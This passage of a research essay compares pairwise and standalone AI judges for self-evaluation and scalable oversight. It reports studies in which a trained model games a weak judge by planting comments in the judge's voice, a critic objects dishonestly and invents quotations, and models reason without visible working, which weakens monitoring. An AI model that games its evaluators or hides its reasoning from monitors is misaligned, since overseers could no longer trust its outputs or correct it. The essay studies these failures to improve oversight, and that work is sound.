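| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

On average, preferences flipped in about 35% of pairwise cases and 9% of standalone ones. The three styles were about equally effective. Larger judges weren't reliably harder to mislead. Assertive rewriting flipped 42.5% of Llama 3.3 70B's pairwise preferences, the highest rate in the study, and 25.5% of Qwen2.5 72B's, the lowest pairwise rate.

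Some of those flips might have happened with any rewriting. Tripathi and colleagues had no control in which the model rewrote the losing answer in a neutral style, and close verdicts can change for trivial reasons. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, replacing the judging prompt with an equivalent one changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. A flip isn't necessarily a mistake either, because the judge's first preference could have been wrong. And on MT-Bench, a politer answer to an open-ended question may be slightly better.

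### Does a coarse score just notice less?

Standalone scores may resist distractors because they barely respond to anything. Suppose a judge gives two answers a 6 and a 4. On a whole-number scale, a more confident tone would have to raise the second answer's score by three points to reverse the preference. A much smaller effect could reverse the preference of a pairwise judge that only slightly favors the first answer. The standalone judge would therefore change its preference less often even if tone affected both judges equally.

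High tie rates don't answer this objection, because a judge that gave every response a 7 would always produce ties. The ties also probably come from whole-number scores. The paper describes weighted averages as well, but these are almost never identical, and in Kwok and colleagues' database example they never tied.

At least one of the paper's printed examples shouldn't have been a tie, though one example can't show how often this happened. The prompt asks whether the Arctic is very cold for most of the year and forbids the words "yes" and "no" anywhere in the response. The original response obeys, but the assertive version says "this is no place for the faint of heart" and uses "no" again later. A judge that gave both the same score would have missed the broken instruction, and the study would have counted its verdict as correct.

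Other studies have found differences that standalone scores missed. In Landesberg's experiments, when GPT-5 compared responses that it had scored the same, its accuracy was 66.3% when the reference labels were close and 94.1% when they were far apart, so some of the ties hid large differences. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests of steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity so that its answers emphasise chosen values. Pairwise judges detected the change, with win rates of 55% to 65%, but the strength of the steering explained less than 3% of the variation in standalone scores.

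Comparison can also pick up differences that standalone scores miss but that shouldn't matter. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested models that judge recorded speech. Adding a second of silence to each end of a clip hardly changed the standalone scores of one judge, UniSRM. When UniSRM compared the padded clip with the original, its preference for the padded one fell to about 7%. Other judges showed mixed effects or many ties, so silence isn't a general weakness, but the example supports the objection that comparison can make a judge react to distractors that barely affect its standalone scores.

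Tripathi and colleagues' other experiment answers part of the objection by varying the real quality of the responses. For each prompt in IFEval-TweakSet, GPT-4 wrote one response that followed all three formatting instructions and others that broke one, two or all three. The researchers then made only the faulty responses more assertive and tested the two larger judges. Before the change, both formats could identify the better response, especially when the faulty one broke several instructions. Afterwards, pairwise accuracy dropped sharply when the faulty response broke one or two instructions, while standalone accuracy stayed about the same.

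If the standalone judges had noticed nothing, they would have given the good and bad responses the same scores. They evidently noticed the broken instructions and gave little weight to the tone. However, a broken formatting instruction is a fairly large fault and easy to check. The experiment doesn't show that a standalone judge would notice a small gap in a long proof, which is the kind of fault that supporters of comparison expect a judge to find by seeing a second answer.

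In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), many models gave every reply to hate speech the same standalone score, so all their pairs tied and their agreement with the reference labels was no better than chance. But when a model varied its scores, standalone judging could be clearly better than comparison. When Qwen2.5 72B judged the coherence of replies, its agreement with the labels was 0.353 using standalone scores and 0.245 using comparison, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Overall, the study found no significant difference between the formats. A developer can fairly easily tell which kind of judge they have by counting the different scores it gives.

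Resistance to distractors is of little use if the scores are already wrong. Tripathi and colleagues also ranked the six MT-Bench chatbots with Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into scores. They then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive and ranked all six again. Under comparison, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B rose considerably. The ranking from standalone scores moved less, but it was less accurate to begin with, since its bottom three had included GPT-4, which was far stronger than LLaMA-13B.

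### Seeing the flaw and choosing the answer anyway

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested both formats on the 319 adversarial pairs in LLMBar, a benchmark of instruction-following. Each pair is designed to fool a judge, with one response that does what the user asked and another that looks impressive but doesn't. For instance, one prompt asks for an example of artificial intelligence. The better response describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. The other lists self-driving cars, voice assistants, medical diagnosis and fraud detection, although the user asked for only one example.

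GPT-3.5 Turbo compared these two responses and chose the list because it was broader. When it analysed each response separately before comparing them, it identified that the list went beyond the request and chose the vacuum cleaner. Jeong and colleagues propose this remedy, which they call PRePair. The judge first writes a short assessment of each response without seeing the other. It then reads both responses and both assessments and picks one.

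The table shows accuracy on the adversarial pairs. Jeong and colleagues didn't report a standalone figure for Claude 3 Haiku.

| Judge | Standalone | Pairwise | Pairwise with written reasoning | PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | – | 40.8% | 41.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 48.6% | 50.5% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 63.0% | 78.1% |
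| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 77.1% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 83.1% | 86.2% |

Standalone scoring was more accurate than plain comparison for all five judges with results in both formats. Three of them were right less than half the time when comparing, which can happen because the faulty responses were designed to look better. The gap between the formats was 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 2 for GPT-4o, the most accurate judge in the study.

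On ordinary responses, however, comparison did better. GPT-4 agreed with people on 67.9% of MT-Bench pairs when it compared the answers and on 54.6% when it scored them separately. Ties explain part of this gap, because the standalone judge gave whole-number scores. But GPT-4 also did better with comparison on RewardBench's chat questions, 95.8% to 88.6%, even though the standalone scores there were weighted averages. Whether comparison helps or harms therefore depends partly on how often the worse answer looks better.

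The judges' explanations suggest why comparison went wrong. Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that ended in the wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the weakness of the response it chose but gave it too little weight. Asking the judges to reason more during the comparison doesn't reliably fix this, and it lowered the accuracy of four of the six.

PRePair raised accuracy over plain comparison for every judge. The paper reports an average gain of 24.48%, but this averages each judge's relative gain, so a weak judge that improves from 36% to 54% contributes 50%. In percentage points, the average gain was 11, and GPT-4o gained 0.3. PRePair was also slightly worse than standalone scoring for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini each scored about 3 points lower with PRePair than with plain comparison, and the other two judges tested scored almost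 the same.

In an ablation, Jeong and colleagues tested whether the judge has to see each response alone by having it write the same kind of separate assessments with both responses in view. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 37.6% this way, so hiding the other response accounted for most of its improvement. GPT-4o scored 86.2% either way. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a simpler method worked almost as well as assessing each response alone. It reached 53.9% when it listed criteria for the task before comparing the responses, and combining the two methods gave 58.3%. Like the results with fixed criteria in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments*, this suggests that a judge is harder to distract when its criteria are set before it compares the responses.

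If a program saves the assessments, PRePair adds only 16 calls to the 120 comparisons needed for 16 candidates, because the program can reuse each candidate's assessment in all 15 of that candidate's comparisons. The assessments could also list faults to fix in a later revision, which a verdict alone can't do.

### How far the results carry over to newer judges

Most of the judges in these two studies were old or small, and later work is mixed on whether their weaknesses persist. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and found almost no preference for longer answers in pairwise mode. The highest score on its measure of this bias was only 0.010, from GPT-4o-mini, so even an older model looked nearly unbiased. The low scores may therefore reflect the measure and the answers more than progress in judging.

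*Judging the Judges* (2026) found much larger effects when the longer answer was padded with filler. Three of its five judges, including a Llama model, favoured the padded answer, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44. GPT-4o was close to neutral, at −0.04, and Claude leaned towards the shorter answer, at −0.12. When the shorter answer had been cut short, all five chose the complete one with at least 88% accuracy. A judge can therefore reward completeness without rewarding length for its own sake, but developers have to test their own judge to know whether it does.

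The same study found that written reasoning was the best single strategy on LLMBar for Claude, GPT-4o and Llama. That conflicts with Jeong and colleagues' results, in which reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy. The two studies used different prompts, and the effect of reasoning probably depends on what the prompt tells the judge to reason about.

Neither Tripathi and colleagues nor Jeong and colleagues had a judge choose among its own attempts at a task. A judge's own attempts probably differ less in tone than the responses in these experiments, where one response had been rewritten or chosen to mislead. If so, the 35% flip rate overstates the danger for self-evaluation. But a model's attempts can still differ in length and complexity. In Singh and colleagues' tests, the two-file patch that beat a simple, correct fix was one of the judge's own attempts.

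### Why a rival can protect a judge or distract it

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, found that text written to deceive judges was significantly more effective against standalone scoring than against comparison. This finding and the distractor results can both be true, although they seem opposed, because a second answer can change how much weight a judge gives to quality and to everything else.

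A simple model shows how. Let $\Delta Q$ be how much better answer A is than answer B on the stated criterion, and let $\Delta f$ be how much more of a distractor A has. Suppose the judge prefers A when

$$w\,\Delta Q + \lambda\,\Delta f > 0,$$

where $w$ is the weight it gives to quality and $\lambda$ the weight it gives to the distractor. When two answers are equally good, $\Delta Q$ is zero, and any positive $\lambda$ is enough to decide the verdict unless the judge declares a tie. Tripathi and colleagues' judges rarely did.

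Suppose that a judge scoring answers alone has $w = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, and that comparing them raises these to 1 and 0.8. If A is better by 1 and the tone is the same, the total is 0.5 for standalone scoring and 1 for comparison. Both formats correctly pick A, but comparison separates the answers more clearly. If B is also much more assertive, so that $\Delta f = -1.5$, the totals become 0.35 and −0.2. Comparison now wrongly picks B, even though it made the judge more sensitive to quality.

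How easily a judge is misled depends on the ratio of $\lambda$ to $w$, and a rival answer can move that ratio either way. In the HMMT problem described earlier, a rival with a different final answer exposed a hidden assumption, which raised $w$ a great deal. An assertive rewrite adds nothing new for the judge to check, and the contrast in tone mostly raises $\lambda$, much as Hsee's hypothesis would predict for a difference that is easy to see only side by side. Deceptive text may score high alone because the judge has nothing to compare it with, then lose when a real answer is next to it. The claim that it would lose is an inference, since the distractor studies and the study of deceptive text used different attacks and different judges.

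Comparison has a further weakness when there are more than two candidates, because changing one can alter how the judge ranks the others. Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 models rank responses A and B together with a third, and then replaced only the third. When the third response came last, this reversed the order of A and B in 7.1% of cases for the 70B model and 10.5% for the 8B model. When it came first, the figures were 13.5% and 17.0%. A candidate too poor to win can therefore still affect which of the other two does. Buvanesh and colleagues reshuffle the groups, which should average out some of this effect because each candidate is compared with many others.

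### What repeated training could exploit

A distractor that makes a judge get a few verdicts wrong in a single test can do far more damage in training, because the model being trained has thousands of chances to find it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a fixed standalone judge. The judge read one solution at a time and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favourable votes.

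Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. An even weaker judge was fooled sooner. The researchers could see the decline because they had an answer key, which they kept out of the training. Without one, a developer would see only the rising reward and wouldn't know when to stop training.

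Kenton and colleagues also saw a distractor emerge during training without anyone introducing it. In early experiments, they rewarded a second copy of the model for persuading the judge that solutions were wrong. With no word limit, its critiques grew much longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer ones. Limiting the critiques to 150 words kept this under control.

The two formats would probably fail in different ways, although no experiment described here has traced this step by step. A judge that scores responses one at a time rewards those that get full marks without the required content, such as the responses described earlier that merely claim to satisfy a rubric. If training rewards responses for beating their group's average, it has little left to reinforce once nearly every response gets full marks. The habit may therefore spread through the model's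 responses and then stop growing.

If a pairwise judge prefers the more assertive of two equally good responses, training makes assertive responses more common. When both responses in a later pair are assertive, the judge still prefers the more assertive one. Any tone the two share cancels out within the comparison, but because pairwise judging has no maximum score, responses can keep getting more assertive from one round to the next. Comparing new responses with a fixed reference answer wouldn't necessarily help, since every assertive response would have the same unearned advantage over a plainly written reference.

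When the same model writes and judges, it could also learn to write outputs that are easier to judge, such as the blank solutions that Singh and colleagues had to guard against in V1-PairRL. A frozen judge removes that incentive but can't adapt when the model finds a weakness in it.

A developer could check for rising distractors by sampling responses at regular intervals, having another model rewrite them in the same plain style, and judging them again. If the trained model's lead over its earlier version mostly disappears, the judge was probably rewarding style. If the lead remains but people or tests still find more errors, the judge is missing faults in the content, which rewriting the style won't reveal.

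## Which format better supports scalable oversight

A person may catch a fault that an AI judge misses, but only if they can check the work, and often nobody can. A proof may run to hundreds of pages, or a code change may touch more files than anyone has time to read. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI on work like this, and one proposal is to have the model do part of the checking by evaluating its own outputs.

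An overseer can want three things from a self-evaluation: a choice of which candidate to read when there is time for only one, a verdict on whether that candidate is acceptable to use, and, unless they are willing to trust the model's judgment, reasons they can check.

Comparison is generally better for choosing which candidate to read, and standalone judging is generally better for deciding whether that candidate is acceptable. Both formats can produce reasons, but the reasons differ in how easily a person can check them. Shao and colleagues built DeepSeekMath-V2 partly on the observation that reviewing a reported error is easier than finding one from scratch. A person can confirm in a minute that step 14 of a proof divides by zero, even if they would never have noticed it themselves, but a reason like "A is more thorough than B" gives them no specific error to confirm.

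Comparison helps an overseer find errors when two answers conflict. At least one is wrong, and the overseer can go straight to the step where they differ, as with the factor of seven in the circle problem. But if both answers make the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it, and only a judge that examines the step itself can report it.

### When every candidate is wrong

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a problem, and each is independently right with probability 0.2. All five are wrong with probability $0.8^5$, or 33%. A judge that has to pick a winner will still pick one in those cases, so even a perfect ranker, which always puts a right answer above a wrong one, picks a right answer only 67% of the time. Its ranking doesn't show the overseer which winners are wrong.

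After the comparison, a standalone judge can run an acceptance test, reading the winner and accepting or rejecting it. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of wrong answers (its false-acceptance rate) and rejects 20% of right ones (its false-rejection rate). Out of 1,000 problems, the comparison produces about 672 right winners and 328 wrong ones. The test accepts 538 of the right ones and 33 of the wrong ones, so 6% of the answers that reach the overseer are wrong instead of 33%. The test also rejects 134 right answers.

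More generally, let $q$ be the probability that the winner is right, $a$ the false-acceptance rate and $r$ the false-rejection rate. The probability that an accepted winner is right is

$$\frac{q(1-r)}{q(1-r) + (1-q)a}.$$

Comparison raises $q$, the share of right answers among those tested, from 0.2 with a single attempt to 0.67. This makes the test's approval more reliable. Of the answers it accepts, 94% are right, compared with 67% with a single attempt.

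The order of the two steps also matters. If the judge tests all five attempts and then compares those that pass, a wrong answer has more chances to get past the test. When all five are wrong, at least one passes 41% of the time.

The table gives the results as a share of all problems, except in the last column. It assumes a perfect ranker throughout.

| Procedure | Right answer submitted | Wrong answer submitted | Nothing submitted | Share of submitted answers that are wrong |
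|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare, no test | 67% | 33% | 0% | 33% |
| Compare, then test the winner | 54% | 3% | 43% | 6% |
| Test all five, then compare those that pass | 58% | 16% | 25% | 22% |
| Compare, then test; attempts fail together | 31% | 6% | 63% | 16% |
| Compare, then test; the judge shares the mistake | 31% | 30% | 39% | 49% |

The last two rows drop the assumption that attempts fail independently, which rarely holds for one model's attempts. Suppose a systematic error in the model makes every attempt wrong on 60% of problems, and each attempt is right half the time on the rest. The average attempt still has a 20% chance of being right, but all five are now wrong on 61% of problems.

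If the model also does the testing, it may have the same misconception when testing as when judging. In the last row, it accepts half of the wrong answers on those problems rather than a tenth, so about half of what reaches the overseer is wrong. Asking the same judge again does little to correct this kind of mistake, since some ranking errors persisted after repeated judging in Buvanesh and colleagues' experiments.

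This is the most serious objection to giving each format a different job, because the two steps can look like independent safeguards when they aren't. Even so, the test reduces the share of problems on which a wrong answer would reach the overseer from 61% to 30%.

### Selection can mislead without any deception

The 10% false-acceptance rate understates the risk of accepting a wrong winner. If every candidate is wrong, the comparison tends to pick the most convincing one, and the acceptance test may accept it for the same reasons it won. Generating more candidates increases this risk.

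Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out a simple case. Suppose that true quality and the judge's score both follow a bell curve and have correlation $\rho$. If the system submits the highest-scoring of $N$ candidates, its expected gain in true quality is

$$\rho \times \text{(the gain a perfect judge would get)}.$$

In this model, a judge with a correlation of 0.5 gets half the benefit of a perfect one. Adding candidates still always helps, but more slowly than it would with a perfect judge.

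In a small programming test, a judge trained on surface features picked from up to 2,048 candidate programs. The true score of its choices peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.10, barely above the 0.08 for a program picked at random. Selecting programs by running them scored 0.83. In a larger version of the test, the judge's score levelled off instead of falling.

The same paper also tested real language models as judges of code. Prompting a model to write programs that would fool the judge didn't work, but selecting from honest attempts produced large gaps between the judge's judgments and the test results. The experiments were small, and a stronger judge did better, but the results suggest that an overseer can't assume a top-scoring answer is safe just because the model wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

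### Critiques that help people find flaws

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) is the classic study of whether a model's criticism helps a human judge. Saunders and colleagues trained OpenAI models to summarise some aspect of a passage and to criticise such summaries. In one example, the summary places a story in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the setting is a video game, which is easy to confirm because the story mentions Minecraft.

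People listed every flaw they could find in a set of summaries, either unaided or with a handful of model-written critiques that they could adopt, edit or ignore. Those with critiques found about 50% more flaws. On summaries by the same model that wrote the critiques, they found at least one flaw in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for people working unaided, and the average rating they gave dropped from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

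People might report more flaws simply because a model suggests them, so Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw and record what it was. Readers who saw the model's critiques found that flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for readers who didn't. The people who wrote these summaries judged 71% of the assisted readers' criticisms valid and 73% of the unassisted readers', so the extra criticisms were mostly valid.

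This is good evidence that standalone critiques can help an overseer, although more than half of the hidden flaws still went unnoticed. People wrote the flawed summaries, so the 45% figure doesn't measure how well a model exposes its own mistakes. The researchers first tried a task based on comparing answers but dropped it because it was harder to work with, so the experiment doesn't show whether comparison would have helped people more.

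The study also provides the best argument for considering a score or preference that comes without an explanation. A model may be able to tell that an answer is flawed without being able to explain the flaw. Saunders and colleagues measured both abilities and found no clear sign that the ability to explain flaws was catching up with the ability to detect them as models grew. An overseer who ignores every low score that lacks a convincing reason will therefore miss some real flaws. Overseers can sensibly use such scores to decide which answers to examine more closely.

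### Debate and consultancy

The closest experiments on judging two answers versus one come from research on debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives the usual definitions of debate and consultancy. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, either a person or another model. In consultancy, one model argues for one answer and replies to the judge's questions. Debate resembles comparing outputs and consultancy resembles judging them one at a time, although in both the judge also hears arguments.

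The best-known results come from 2024 experiments with models that are now old. Khan and colleagues asked questions about a long passage that the debaters could read and the judge could not, and debate beat consultancy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) explains that this advantage weakened when the judge could read the passage too, so part of the benefit came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked.

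That matters for self-evaluation, where the judge can usually see the whole output but has difficulty checking it. A 2024 paper led by Zachary Kenton studied this case by pairing strong debaters with weaker judges on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. It found that debate had smaller gains over consultancy.

According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Khan and colleagues found that judges in consultancy agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. This would be a problem for any plan to have one capable model defend one answer.

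But the design exaggerates the problem. The experimenters told the consultant which answer to argue for, and that answer was wrong half the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%, however much the consultant knew. A model that chooses its own answer usually picks the one it thinks is right. Later researchers use a fairer baseline called "open consultancy", in which the model chooses which answer to defend.

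### What newer tests with human judges found

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran both procedures with human judges. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as mirror life. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic.

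| Procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one human judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, one human judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, weighted vote of several people | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped, but 57.6% accuracy is still poor supervision when guessing would get 50%. The consultancy result has the flaw described above, because the researchers assigned the consultant each statement in turn. Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate on one claim improved people's judgment of a related claim. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

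Debate was less reliable with AI judges. When Carro and colleagues gave the judges no starting belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Both models started out well above the human judges, so their accuracy had less room to rise and more room to fall.

Instead of debating, the two models can work through their disagreement together. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared this approach with debate for one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Collaboration did 6.3% better than debate with the weakest judges but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with stronger ones. According to the paper, weak judges find it easier to follow a step-by-step resolution than to judge an argument, while strong judges learn from the conflict. But a weak judge that relies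 on the models' agreement will have trouble catching an error they share.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of seeing a second answer, because debate also adds an opponent who is trying to win and arguments that weren't in either answer. A judge comparing two finished proofs gets neither, so the gains from debate are weak evidence that ordinary comparison helps with oversight.

### One answer and a critic

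Elasky and colleagues come much closer to separating the effect of having an opponent from the effect of having a second answer. In their version of debate, a model writes one answer and argues for it. The same model then acts as a critic, saying whether it agrees and why, without writing a competing solution. A weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. They compare this with open consultancy, which has no critic.

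The tests used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with known answers. The gains below are in macro-F1, which weights right and wrong answers equally.

| Model that writes and criticises | Judge | Task | Gain from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | Code | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points |
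| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |

The largest gain on code fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained significant. In the three pairs that improved, the judge's false-acceptance rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while its false-rejection rate stayed about the same. False acceptance is the error an overseer most needs to reduce, as the worked example shows. On code, adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't close the gap.

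In the two pairs that didn't improve, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked less for themselves when they had a critic. In a sample of GPT-OSS-20B's correct verdicts, it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. A critic's reasons can therefore make oversight worse if the overseer reads them without checking them.

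Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so a single critique of a single answer provides most of it with much less computation than several rounds of argument. A developer could use such a critique in the acceptance test, and asking for it in a fresh conversation would also avoid self-attribution bias. The conditions for success are still only a reasonable hypothesis, because the evidence comes from just five pairs of models, and nobody has shown that they hold for essays or research plans.

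The debate-training study by Kenton and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The model learned, among other tricks, to get wrong solutions past the standalone judge by adding comments in the judge's voice. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge also became less thorough, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

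Training a critic alongside the writer raised peak accuracy by about two points, to 74.7%. Accuracy then held steady instead of falling, which is more useful because an overseer without an answer key wouldn't need to know exactly when to stop training.

However, the critic was dishonest. It learned to object even to correct solutions, although its usual prompt told it to confirm them. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solutions it was attacking and often convinced the judge. An overseer would have to check each objection against the output, the same need that led Shao and colleagues to use meta-verification.

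Kenton and colleagues also tried a judge that compared two solutions from separate attempts and chose the one it preferred. The model learned to exploit this judge faster than the one that graded single solutions, because the comparative judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. One likely cause is that many pairs contain two right solutions or two wrong ones, so irrelevant features determine the choice.

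This is the most direct test of the two formats under the conditions that matter for scalable oversight, and comparison did worse. But the test involved only one judge and one kind of task, and it used comparison only as a training reward. It is much weaker evidence against using comparison once, to choose among finished candidates, with a separate test afterwards.

### Verdicts that an overseer must check from the output

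Reading how a model reached a self-evaluation is becoming a less dependable way for an overseer to judge that evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

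One of these properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning on hard problems. AISI gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best result from earlier models was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

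Models will probably keep getting better at reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) links this ability to basic progress in training, since models that are better at predicting text are also better at unwritten reasoning. OpenAI expects more intelligent systems to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

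Neither study tested models as judges, so applying their results to self-evaluation is an inference. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without visible working can presumably also reach a verdict that way, then write an explanation that played no part in it. The explanation might still be correct, but the overseer can't use it as a record of how the model decided.

When less of a judge's reasoning is visible, an overseer can still check specific claims about the output, such as "step 14 divides by zero" or "this program crashes on an empty list", without knowing how the judge noticed the fault. A preference for one proof over another, or a score of 9, doesn't identify anything specific to check, so its value depends entirely on the judge's reliability. Less visible reasoning therefore strengthens the case for standalone critiques that point to specific faults, and for outputs that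 include evidence of their correctness, such as tests or machine-checkable proofs.

Comparison still has one advantage here. If two attempts give different final answers, the overseer knows, without reading any reasoning, that at least one is wrong. The overseer learns much less when attempts agree, since the most common answer can be wrong, as it was on the HMMT problem.

A standalone judge poses a similar problem when it reports no errors, because the overseer has nothing specific to check. Shao and colleagues argue that a proof is more likely to be valid if a large effort to find errors has failed. This is reasonable if the judge can find the kind of error the proof contains. To know how much weight to give a report of no errors, an overseer needs to know the judge's false-acceptance rate, but that rate can't be measured on work that nobody can fully check, because there is no answer key.

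The misleading summaries in Saunders and colleagues' study suggest a way round this. A developer could plant known errors in outputs that experts have already checked, mix them with ordinary outputs, and count how many of the flawed ones the judge accepts. The judge would have to reject about 300 flawed outputs without accepting any to show with 95% confidence that it accepts fewer than 1%. That result would apply only to the kinds of error people thought to plant. The mistakes a model misses in its own work may be of a different kind, so the true rate could be higher.
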